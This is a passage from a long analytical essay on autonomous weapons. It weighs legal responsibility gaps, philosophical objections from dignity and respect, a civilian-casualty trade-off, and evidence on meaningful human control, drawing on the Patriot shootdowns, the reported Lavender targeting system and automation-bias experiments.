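Command responsibility looks more promising because it doesn't require the commander to intend the crime, but it is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty if she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that forces under her control were committing or about to commit crimes, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a drone can't form criminal intent or be punished by its commander. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a commander may get no warning before a very fast machine causes harm.

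### Is existing law enough?

*Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, concluded that commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers could all escape liability for an unforeseen killing, leaving a gap in legal accountability. Lawsuits would seldom help, because American law gives the armed forces and their contractors broad immunity and most war victims can't afford to sue abroad. The two groups' 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, extended the argument to policing and said the gap threatens victims' right to a remedy. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against these weapons, stresses that designers can't foresee how a learning system will act once it is in use.

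Other lawyers think these worries prove little. Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that people remain accountable for how they program and use an autonomous weapon, even if nobody controls each attack. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states in the UN treaty on conventional weapons have similarly affirmed that such weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. That principle gives armies guidance, but it doesn't create a crime for which a careless commander could go to prison.

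IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses Neha Jain's search for existing legal doctrines that could close the gap. One candidate is the rule that a person who commits a crime through an innocent agent, such as a child sent to deliver a bomb, is guilty of that crime. The rule would cover a commander who uses a drone to murder, but prosecutors could already convict her without it. It doesn't help with the drone over the crowded field, because prosecutors would still have to prove that the commander had the required intent.

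Kevin Jon Heller, as Bo explains, accepts that a genuine malfunction would leave nobody guilty, but points out that the same is true when a soldier honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it. He thinks this gap in responsibility should trouble us only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave. Bo replies that we needn't accept the existing gap. Many "mistakes" in war come from faulty systems that armies could fix, and software adds more people who can blame one another. She expects the law to rely more on whether the accused could foresee the risk and failed to supervise the weapon.

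Critics and defenders of existing law disagree less than they seem to. Using a drone to commit murder is already a crime, and hardly anyone wants to imprison a careful officer for a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen. The disputed cases are those in which a commander was reckless. A clear rule making it a crime for commanders to consciously take an unjustifiable risk with civilians' lives would cover most of these cases, and it would apply to artillery too.

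### Making the state pay and explain

A state can owe compensation even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and it must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The law professor Rebecca Crootof goes further by proposing "war torts", civil wrongs for which states would have to pay even if no individual had committed a crime. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that her proposal addresses a machine's inability to form criminal intent by making the state responsible. It could also give governments a financial reason to test weapons better. But war victims rarely have access to a court that can make a foreign state pay.

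A family may also receive money without an explanation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* warns that a state could collect all the evidence needed to establish responsibility and disclose none of it to its own public. Arkin has proposed a "responsibility advisor", software that would tell a commander before a launch which choices she is answerable for. If it also recorded who set the target profile, the area and the time limit, an investigator could tell the family who made each decision, though the record might not explain why the weapon's software mistook their son for a fighter.

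### Whom do people blame?

In the IEET article, John Danaher fears a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a robot's crime but no suitable person exists. They may then pick a scapegoat, such as an operator who could not have caught the error. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect such worries to an older dispute about how far feelings like resentment should shape our idea of responsibility.

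Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested these reactions with a version of Sparrow's case. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after attention and language checks. Participants read about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some read that the pilot was an experienced human named Woods, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 (none) to 7 (complete).

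The table gives the differences between the groups' average ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers varied. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

| | US | Japan | Germany | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra blame for a human pilot, compared with a machine | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| Extra blame for the general if he sent a machine | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
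| Difference in average blame for pilot and general together | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The differences in the bottom row are not statistically significant. Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, and much of the blame not placed on the machine went to the general. They still blamed the machine, giving it an average rating above the middle of the scale overall, which contradicts Sparrow's expectation that people would balk at blaming a machine. In an earlier experiment described in The Gradient, a robot wrongly told people that they had lost a game, and 65 per cent of them held it at least partly accountable.

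Participants in Kneer and Christen's study blamed a general more for sending a machine than for sending a human, though he got less blame than a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself. Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse superiors who work with machines, but the first comparison suggests the opposite. They also cite a 2022 experiment by other researchers in which people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated it to a person, so the question isn't settled.

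The story described a deliberate atrocity against soldiers and presented EMEX2 as making its own decisions. People might react differently to a drone that killed a farmer by mistake. Online ratings also can't predict what a court would do after hearing months of evidence about software tests and orders.

### How often do soldiers answer for war crimes?

Bo acknowledges that criminal cases about unlawful attacks in battle are scarce, and when she wrote in 2025 nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting. Cases are scarce partly because many people contribute to a strike. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who write that after civilians die "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible".

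The best figures for one army come from a database of 781 possible war crimes by American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, which *The New Yorker*'s podcast *In the Dark* published in 2024. Military investigators had dismissed at least 65 per cent of the cases because they did not believe a crime had occurred. In 151 cases they found probable cause to believe that someone had broken the law or the rules on using force. The reporters identified 572 alleged perpetrators in those cases, and 130 of them (about 23 per cent) were convicted. Fewer than one in five of the alleged perpetrators appear to have been sentenced to any confinement, and the median sentence was eight months.

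These numbers cover only incidents that somebody reported and the military recorded. They also include murders and beatings, where the culprit is relatively easy to identify. Mistaken strikes lead to even less punishment. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, which killed 42 people, it gave 16 service members administrative punishments such as reprimands and brought no criminal charges.

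Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore remove a fairly small chance of punishment in most cases. It would remove more in the worst ones, since a court sentenced Green to life in prison. But while investigators can't replay what a soldier saw, they could rerun a machine's software on the images it recorded, check the commander's settings and see whether she ignored a failed test. Prosecutors might then find a reckless drone launch easier to prove than a reckless rifle shot, if the army had kept the recordings and was willing to hand them over.

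## Is it wrong for a machine to decide to kill, even if fewer people die?

It may be wrong for a machine to decide to kill, but nobody has given a convincing reason to think it so wrong that an army should let more civilians die to avoid it. Several objections would remain even if the software never mistook a civilian for a soldier and someone was always held responsible for its errors. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* advises campaigners to rely on these objections. If they object only that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, their objection will no longer apply if engineers fix the problem, as they may one day do. It also suggests that it is acceptable for machines to kill any number of soldiers.

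### Killing only after a person has thought about it

Asaro and the lawyer Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful executions, both think that killing requires human deliberation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to kill someone unless a human being has considered whether this person should die in this situation.
2. When an autonomous weapon attacks, no human being has considered that. Software has matched sensor readings with a target profile.
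3. So it is wrong to kill people with autonomous weapons, however accurate they are.

Asaro defends step 1 partly by pointing to the legal guidelines for soldiers. Before attacking a civilian who seems to have joined the fighting, soldiers should consider whether his act is likely to harm one side's forces, whether the harm follows directly from the act, and whether he acted to support the other side. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) explains that Asaro thinks such guidelines need interpretation, unlike the rules of chess. Asaro also compares an attack with a trial. A defendant is entitled to have people weigh the evidence and hear his objections, and in Asaro's view a program could not give him justice however often it reached the right verdict.

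Heyns also argues that without human deliberation, the choice of target is arbitrary, which violates the right to life. He thinks the weapon violates the victim's dignity too, the standing that forbids others to treat a human being as a mere thing. It reduces the victim to "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. Heyns thinks the citizens in whose name the army kills also lose dignity, because they have given up the chance to make a moral decision.

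ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns calling the use of force by autonomous weapons an "affront to human dignity", but he was writing about law enforcement, where the rules on killing are much stricter than in war. In war, soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers at almost any time, so it is unclear what right a robot could violate by doing the same. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) argues that soldiers still have a right not to be killed arbitrarily, inhumanely or without anyone being accountable.

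*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre, an American writer and former soldier, that shows what deliberation can achieve. A little Afghan girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The law might have allowed the snipers to shoot her, but they didn't. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target might have shot her.

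The story is good evidence that deliberation saves lives. Step 1 needs more support than that, because it requires deliberation even where it would save nobody. By that standard, a great deal of ordinary warfare would also be wrong. A soldier who fires back at a muzzle flash has no time to consider the man behind it, and an artillery crew shelling a wood doesn't consider anyone in it individually. Asaro accepts some of this. He says the person who decides must have enough time, training and information, and that we shouldn't lower our standards just because armies often put people in positions where they can't think. His position is consistent, but a government that keeps its artillery can't use the principle to oppose only drones.

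Step 2 is also too simple. A commander who sends a drone over a belt of trees has deliberated about a kind of person in a particular place, though not about the man who dies. This is close to what a gunner does if the area is a trench line and the mission is short, but far from it if the drone may search a city for a week. The argument is therefore much stronger against long missions over wide areas than against short missions over small ones.

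Asaro also offers a practical reply to people who cite the machines' accuracy. If software can tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers can, he says, armies should use it to advise soldiers and leave the decision to them. This would keep much of the benefit without giving up human deliberation, at least where soldiers have a working radio link to the weapon.

### What does dignity add?

Dignity is a useful word in diplomacy because people who disagree about almost everything else can accept it. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls it an open concept that has allowed fierce adversaries to agree since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. That openness causes trouble in an argument, because people can mean different things by the word. Heyns is thinking of a victim whom nobody regards as a person. The legal scholar Ozlem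 Ulgen, whose view Amanda Sharkey also describes, adds that the attackers face no physical danger and that civilians suffer from living under the threat. Both of these points apply just as well to piloted drones.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that people who want a ban on grounds of dignity need to find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. They haven't agreed on one. The table tests three candidates against familiar weapons.

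| Weapon | Does a person pick out the victim? | Can the victim appeal to someone who could stop the attack? | Does a device check the victim against a profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Piloted drone | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Artillery shell | Rarely | No | No |
| Cruise missile | Rarely | No | No |
| Anti-personnel mine | No | No | Yes, by weight |
| Autonomous drone | No | No | Yes, by appearance |

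None of the features in the table is unique to the autonomous drone. It differs from a mine mainly in that it checks more about its victim before it explodes, and that hardly makes killing someone with it more insulting.

Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, asks why it should violate our dignity if machines decide whether we live or die, and frames the problem as violence by something without consciousness against someone who has it. This is more exact than "dignity", and it captures the thought that nothing in the machine could grasp what it was doing. But a mine isn't conscious either, and if we say that the real violence in a minefield comes from the soldiers who laid it, we can say the same of the commander who launched the drone. Haiden's description also wouldn't cover a conscious weapon, though few people who fear killer robots would find one more reassuring.

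Concern for dignity can also favour autonomous weapons. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly and in misery, and asks whether a weapon that killed instantly might be an improvement. Scharre similarly remarks that robots don't kill people in a fundamentally different way from soldiers, but the Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* replies that this misses the point. The dignity objection concerns what moral agents owe one another, and killing someone painlessly can still show contempt for them.

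Amanda Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways, but so do other weapons and technologies. She supports a ban and advises its supporters to combine dignity with other objections, such as the machines' poor judgement and the danger of more wars. Her advice seems right, because the offence to dignity is troubling but isn't enough to justify banning these weapons while allowing artillery.

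### Respect between the killer and the killed

Sparrow tries to say precisely what is missing when a machine selects its victim. He builds on a 1972 essay, "War and Massacre", in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked why some ways of fighting are wrong whatever they achieve. Sparrow's argument can be put in four steps:

1. Even in war, whatever we deliberately do to an enemy must be "aimed at him as a subject", in Nagel's words. It must express an attitude to him and not merely to the situation.
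2. An attacker who asks whether this person is a fighter or a civilian meets that demand, because she is acknowledging that he might have a right not to be attacked.
3. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody asks this about the victim, so the relation between persons is missing.
4. So the attack fails to respect him, even if he is a lawful target.

Sparrow himself identifies the weak point: step 3 treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it is the killer, and the relation holds between her and the people she means to kill. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. Sparrow therefore concedes that the strong form of his argument works only if the robot does the killing. Otherwise, whether the attack is disrespectful depends largely on what people conventionally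 take to be disrespectful.

Sparrow thinks convention is enough to justify a ban, and compares killing by robot to mutilating corpses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, and societies disagree about what counts as mutilation, but it is still a war crime because it expresses contempt for him. Sparrow believes most people think sending a robot to kill someone also expresses contempt, though how many do, and why, is a separate question.

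In their reply to Sparrow, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that he has found no real difference between autonomous weapons and the ones armies already accept. In their view, if a gunner shows enough respect for people she will never see, so does an officer who launches an autonomous drone. They add that if sending soldiers would be permissible but sending machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is consistent with the ordinary idea of respect.

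The comparison with artillery, cruise missiles and mines shows that Sparrow's critics are consistent, but it can't show that killing with those weapons is respectful. Someone could accept the comparison and condemn all of them. Sparrow notes that people already feel uneasy about killing from far away, and especially about mines. But states banned anti-personnel mines largely because they harm civilians, so the ban gives little support to an argument that is meant to hold even when civilians are safe.

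Convention is a poor foundation for an absolute prohibition. People may get used to robots, and on Sparrow's account the disrespect would then fade, even though the robots would be killing as before. Conventions of respect also give way when lives are at stake. For example, an army should bury enemy dead according to the enemy's customs, but not if ten people will die in the attempt.

Treating the robot as a tool is most convincing when people make most of the choices. In *Robots and Respect Revisited*, Sparrow turns from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations. If planning software chose a drone's target profile, area and time limit, and the officer merely approved the plan, it would be much harder to say that the drone was carrying out her judgement about whom to kill.

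### Can moral judgement be written down as rules?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raised two other objections in a joint article in 2015, before Purves and Jenkins wrote their reply to Sparrow. One of them concerns rules:

1. Deciding well whom to kill takes moral judgement.
2. Nobody can turn moral judgement into a complete set of rules that someone with no moral sense could follow.
3. A machine can only follow rules that people have written for it.
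4. So a machine can't decide well whom to kill.

Philosophers who otherwise disagree support step 2. Some think general moral principles are nearly useless, while John Stuart Mill believed in such principles but still thought that almost every rule of conduct needs exceptions. In Scharre's story, a rule against attacking children would have protected the girl with the radio. But it would also protect a sixteen-year-old firing a machine gun, so programmers would have to add an exception. They would then need an exception to that exception for a boy whom adults have forced to carry a rifle he doesn't intend to use.

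Step 3 accurately describes Arkin's ethical governor, in which people write each prohibition in advance, but not systems that learn. To train a neural network, engineers show it many thousands of labelled examples and let an algorithm adjust millions of numbers until the network's answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for what surrender looks like. The network learns patterns that its makers may be unable to state, somewhat as children learn what cruelty is from examples rather than from a definition.

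A defender of the objection could reply that a trained network still follows rules, since a computer runs it by doing arithmetic. But "rules" then means any procedure that a computer can carry out, and step 2 becomes the much bolder claim that no such procedure could match human judgement. The fact that people can't write morality down doesn't support that claim, because they can't write down how they recognise a friend's face either, and computers now recognise faces.

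So for learned systems the objection no longer holds in principle, but a practical worry about evidence remains. Engineers can read the governor's rules and argue about them, but they can't read a network's millions of numbers in the same way, so they have to test it. The cases that take the most judgement are the ones least like the training examples. People also have to label those examples, which requires them to settle hard cases in advance, much as writing rules did. If the army labels the girl with the radio as a target because the law allows it, the network will learn to attack people like her.

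### Killing for the right reasons

The other objection that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make would apply to a machine whose judgement was perfect:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine can't act for reasons at all.
3. So it is wrong to leave the decision to a machine.

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the example Purves and his co-authors use to defend this. A sociopath joins an army that is defending his country against an invasion. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the harm an act would do to someone as a reason against it. He kills many enemy soldiers, and because he is good at following orders, he never attacks a civilian or uses excessive force. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to war. Purves and his co-authors think a machine resembles him in every way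 that matters, so we should be equally uneasy about sending one.

Machine learning makes no difference to this objection, which concerns the reasons for a decision and not its content. A trained network might spare every surrendering soldier, as the sociopath does, without doing so for moral reasons. Purves and his co-authors draw on theories of action in which acting for a reason requires an attitude, such as the belief that something counts in favour of the act. Training on more examples will improve a network's decisions without giving it such an attitude. A critic would have to dispute step 2, perhaps by arguing that a system acts for moral reasons if it responds reliably to the facts that matter morally. That dispute is about minds, so better results in recognising surrender wouldn't settle it.

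The philosopher Michael Robillard rejects the argument. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he says that the critics' view is incoherent because it holds that the weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If the weapon isn't an agent, the decisions and the reasons for them belong to the people who built and deployed it. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) likewise describes these weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), Robillard concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". Some opponents of the weapons agree that the machine carries out human choices, but they count this against it. Amanda Sharkey cites Johnson and Axinn, who object that a machine can only follow its programmers' values. Robillard thinks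 this is why the machine poses no new problem of principle.

Robillard's reply works well for simple weapons, but less well as the software makes finer distinctions. A commander who sends a drone against the infantry in the trees may have an excellent reason, to stop an invasion, and that is also her reason for killing whoever fits the profile. But suppose the girl with the radio walks under the drone, and the network, which was trained on no one like her, classifies her as a fighter. The commander had no reason to kill her in particular, and the programmers had never considered such a case. We can still blame them for taking the risk, but it is hard to argue that the girl was killed for their reasons.

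Dombrovszki answers that soldiers don't need the right reasons. Just war theory traditionally requires right intention of the leaders who start a war, and he thinks it is enough if commanders give their orders with the right intention. He regards the resemblance to the sociopath as intended, because armies want machines without moral feelings so that they will follow orders precisely. This reply is uncomfortable, since obedient machines would have joined in at My Lai if their owners had told them to. That is a reason to worry about what such machines might do, but it doesn't show that a lawful killing becomes wrong because the killer has no feelings about it.

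### Driverless cars

Dombrovszki's main complaint is that philosophers apply a double standard. A driverless car may also have to make a choice that kills someone, and it too acts without moral reasons. Philosophers mostly try to solve this problem so that the cars can go on the road, but they treat the same problem in a weapon as grounds for a ban. He cites an estimate that human error causes more than 90 per cent of traffic accidents. If driverless cars halved the number of deaths, few people would insist on human drivers just because humans can act for moral reasons.

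Purves, Jenkins and Strawser anticipated the comparison with self-driving cars and gave two differences. People build cars for a peaceful purpose, and a car will rarely have to choose between lives, whereas an autonomous weapon would kill routinely. Dombrovszki replies that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of civilians should count, which makes the difference in frequency small. But Dombrovszki assumes what is in dispute, because Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object to a machine choosing to kill anyone, including a soldier whom the army may lawfully kill.

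The difference in purpose is more important. A pedestrian benefits from safer roads and could reasonably accept a small risk from driverless cars in return. An enemy soldier gets nothing from the drone that targets him, so its owners can't justify it to him in the same way, though they couldn't justify a rifle to him that way either. Dombrovszki is therefore right that driverless cars undermine the general claim that machines without moral reasons must never make decisions about life and death, but the cars don't show that it is acceptable to build a machine for killing. Purves and his co-authors say they would accept it if their argument also ruled out driverless cars.

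### Ten deaths or twenty

Suppose an army is going to attack a town where enemy troops are dug in, and jamming has cut every radio link. Soldiers would kill 20 civilians, by mistake or as bystanders, while autonomous weapons would kill 10. Both would kill the same number of enemy soldiers. Attacking with soldiers would be permissible, and calling off the attack would be worse than carrying it out in either way.

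Arkin would send the machines, because he judges them by whether they do better than soldiers. Jenkins and Purves could agree, since they think saving civilians in this way is consistent with respect for the enemy. In the 2015 article, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also treat their objection as a serious reason against the weapons that other reasons can outweigh, for example if the machines make far fewer mistakes than soldiers, though they don't say how many lives the machines would have to save. They accept that a smart landmine that spared civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine doesn't, because only the smart one chooses whom to kill. They also accept that its benefits might still make it the better weapon.

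Asaro and Heyns would refuse to send the machines. So would Sparrow, who thinks using the weapon is itself disrespectful, whatever its effects. *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) gives a rule for such conflicts. Duties and rights come first wherever they apply, and consequences settle only the remaining cases. The rule permits full autonomy for some systems that defend against objects such as rockets, but forbids it for weapons that kill people. It would forbid the machines here even if they killed one civilian and the soldiers killed twenty.

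If we weigh the wrong of letting a machine choose to kill against the lives it saves, we can calculate how serious that wrong must be to justify sending soldiers instead. Suppose the attack kills 100 enemy soldiers either way, along with 10 civilians if machines are sent and 20 if soldiers are. Let *e* be the extra wrong of dying by a machine's choice, as a fraction of the badness of one civilian death. The enemy deaths are the same on both sides, so they cancel, but the extra wrong applies to all 110 people the machines kill. Sending machines is therefore as bad as 10 + 110*e* civilian deaths, compared with 20 for sending soldiers. Sending soldiers is better only if *e* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With 1,000 enemy dead, 1 per cent would be enough. Many philosophers would object to that last result, because they doubt that slight wrongs to a thousand people can add up to something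 worse than ten deaths.

If the commander sends soldiers on principle, ten more civilians die than if she had sent the machines. Nobody can identify the extra ten, because the soldiers and the machines would have killed different people. But if 10,000 people live in the town, she has raised each resident's risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, and she owes all of them a reason for doing so.

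She could say that she wanted a human being to consider each person before killing him, but nobody considered most of the twenty in that way. They died because a soldier mistook them for fighters or because they were standing nearby. The residents would face twice the risk so that the army could show a certain regard for the enemy soldiers. Surely the most important way for an army to respect a civilian as a person is to try hard not to kill her.

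The commander also can't rely on the usual defence of absolute rules. We often think a person may refuse to do wrong even if somebody else will then do something worse. For instance, a doctor may refuse to kill one hostage even if a gangster threatens to kill five others if the doctor refuses. But the commander's own army kills the civilians in either case, so she can't treat the ten additional deaths as somebody else's doing. The case of the sociopath raises the same difficulty. If he would kill ten civilians in the town and a decent, compassionate soldier would kill twenty, it is hard to believe that the residents should have to face the decent soldier.

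Opponents of the weapons can give the residents a better reason by arguing that the choice affects more than one town. If armies get used to sending machines, they may attack more often, and careless or cruel people may get the machines too. Over many years, a general refusal to use them might then save more lives than it loses. That prediction could well be true, but it needs evidence, and the argument no longer depends on the claim that killing by machine is wrong in itself.

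The ten civilians who would die if she sent the machines have claims too. The army owes their families an investigation, an explanation and compensation, and it owes them no less because ten other people survived. It also owes everyone in the town a serious search for a third option. Suppose the soldiers could use the same software as an adviser, as Asaro proposes, and killed eleven civilians with its help. Leaving the decision to humans would then mean one extra death instead of ten, and far more people could accept that. But the decision is only left to humans if the soldiers still use their own judgement when a machine advises them.

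## Does keeping a person in the loop preserve human judgement?

Keeping a person in the loop preserves human judgement only if that person has information of her own, time to use it and a practical way to refuse. Soldiers have approved attacks when they did not have all three, and in experiments many people abandoned a correct judgement because a machine gave a different answer. Asaro and Heyns object to autonomous weapons because no human considers whether the victim should die. Their objection also applies when an officer approves whatever her software recommends, because she formally makes the decision without considering that question.

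### What meaningful human control requires

Campaigners and many governments therefore ask for meaningful human control, which requires more than a person's approval. As Devitt notes, delegates to the UN talks said in 2018 that operators should know a weapon's characteristics, be sure it suits the surroundings and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions. She also describes how the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to base the idea on "guidance control", a term from the debate about free will. A person has guidance control over an action if she reasons her way to it, can change course for moral reasons and makes up her own mind. Devitt compares two archers who are equally keen to hit the bullseye. The expert senses the wind and shoots during a lull, but the novice can't guide the arrow to the target. An officer may likewise intend to kill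 only fighters and still lack control, because she doesn't know when her software fails.

In practice, the main demands are that the person knows what the target is and who is nearby, has time to deliberate, can stop the attack, and sets limits in advance on where the weapon may strike, for how long, and what kinds of target it may strike.

Limits on where and how long a weapon operates can partly make up for not knowing whom it will hit. A commander who sends an autonomous drone over an empty trench line for ten minutes can't say whom it will hit, but she can predict fairly well what it will do. An officer who approves names on a screen can veto any of them but may know almost nothing about the people. The officer may therefore have very little control despite being in the loop, while the commander can have a fair amount from outside it.

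### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Breaking Defense reports that two of eleven Patriot launches brought down allied aircraft. In automatic mode, a Patriot fires unless somebody stops it, while in semi-automatic mode a soldier has to approve. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a soldier approved an attack on a target the system had misidentified.

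The army had prepared its crews to do this. Its guidance made automatic mode the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide, and its training relied on rote drills. The Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. But according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and only nine missile attacks in 30 days. If the system had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

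The US Navy runs a very similar system, Aegis, differently. Several sailors help identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. But the *Vincennes*, which shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, was an Aegis ship, and its crew overrode a computer that was right. Teaching operators to distrust a machine may therefore only replace one kind of mistake with another, unless they can tell which of its outputs are wrong.

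A crew facing a ballistic missile has seconds to decide, while an officer choosing targets among infantry or militants often has longer. The Patriot cases are therefore better evidence about bad training than about how much a person could contribute with enough time.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Lavender is a decision-support system that ranks people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Israeli officers who used it were not responding to an incoming missile. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described the system in an April 2024 investigation based on six unnamed intelligence sources. Democracy Now!, which interviewed the investigation's author, Yuval Abraham, reports that Lavender listed up to 37,000 Palestinians. According to Fortune (2024), Israel had historically allowed assassinations only of senior Hamas operatives, after a thorough assessment.

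Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reprints a passage in which one source says that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". He says he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. He and his colleagues reportedly did this knowing the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

At that speed, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch the women and girls among them but miss every man the software had wrongly marked.

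The Israeli military denies much of this. It says it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also doubt that officers had only seconds to decide. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they think the errors came from the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. Outsiders can't settle these disputes without the army's records.

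Even the second account offers little reassurance to people who want human judgement about each victim. If commanders set a threshold and officers approved everyone above it, the real human decision was about a category of people, much like choosing a target profile for an autonomous drone. The second account also places the fault with the commanders. A human veto protects civilians only if the person holding it is willing to use it. Speaking of current conflicts in general, Conroy told the Red Cross conference that people in the loop had meticulously planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians, and that the software did exactly what they asked.

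### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiments on decisions to kill. Participants played drone operators. In each of twelve rounds, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but it told participants only that it could be wrong.

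When the robot disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their answers in 58.3 per cent of cases, and 423 people online did so in 67.3 per cent. They reversed their decisions on whether to kill at similar rates, 61.9 per cent in the laboratory and 66.7 per cent online. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before the advice to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than random guessing.

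Deferring may have been reasonable given what the participants knew. They had barely seen the pictures, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. The online group also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. An officer who sees only a summary on a screen, and never learns who died, is in a similar position. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation. That may not be enough, because their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke. The researchers also stress that the task doesn't resemble real military targeting, and they tested no soldiers.

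In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. The cadets looked at aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from a 2022 survey in nine countries. After adjusting for sex, age, skill at the task and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3 per cent of the trials where they got it, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). The public hardly responded to that information.

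These results suggest that automation bias isn't inevitable, but they can't show that military training made the difference, because the cadets also already knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. The 8.3 per cent figure comes only from the easier rounds, where participants, unlike Holbrook's, could check the advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. But the number of trials they counted suggests that this figure includes trials in which a participant's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to reject.

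Knowing a little about AI may make people trust it more. In the 2022 survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults. Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of all recommendations. About half of the recommendations would have agreed with them anyway, so they switched in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements, not far below the rate in Holbrook's laboratory. With AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with some background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Half of the advice was correct, so switching wasn't always a mistake.

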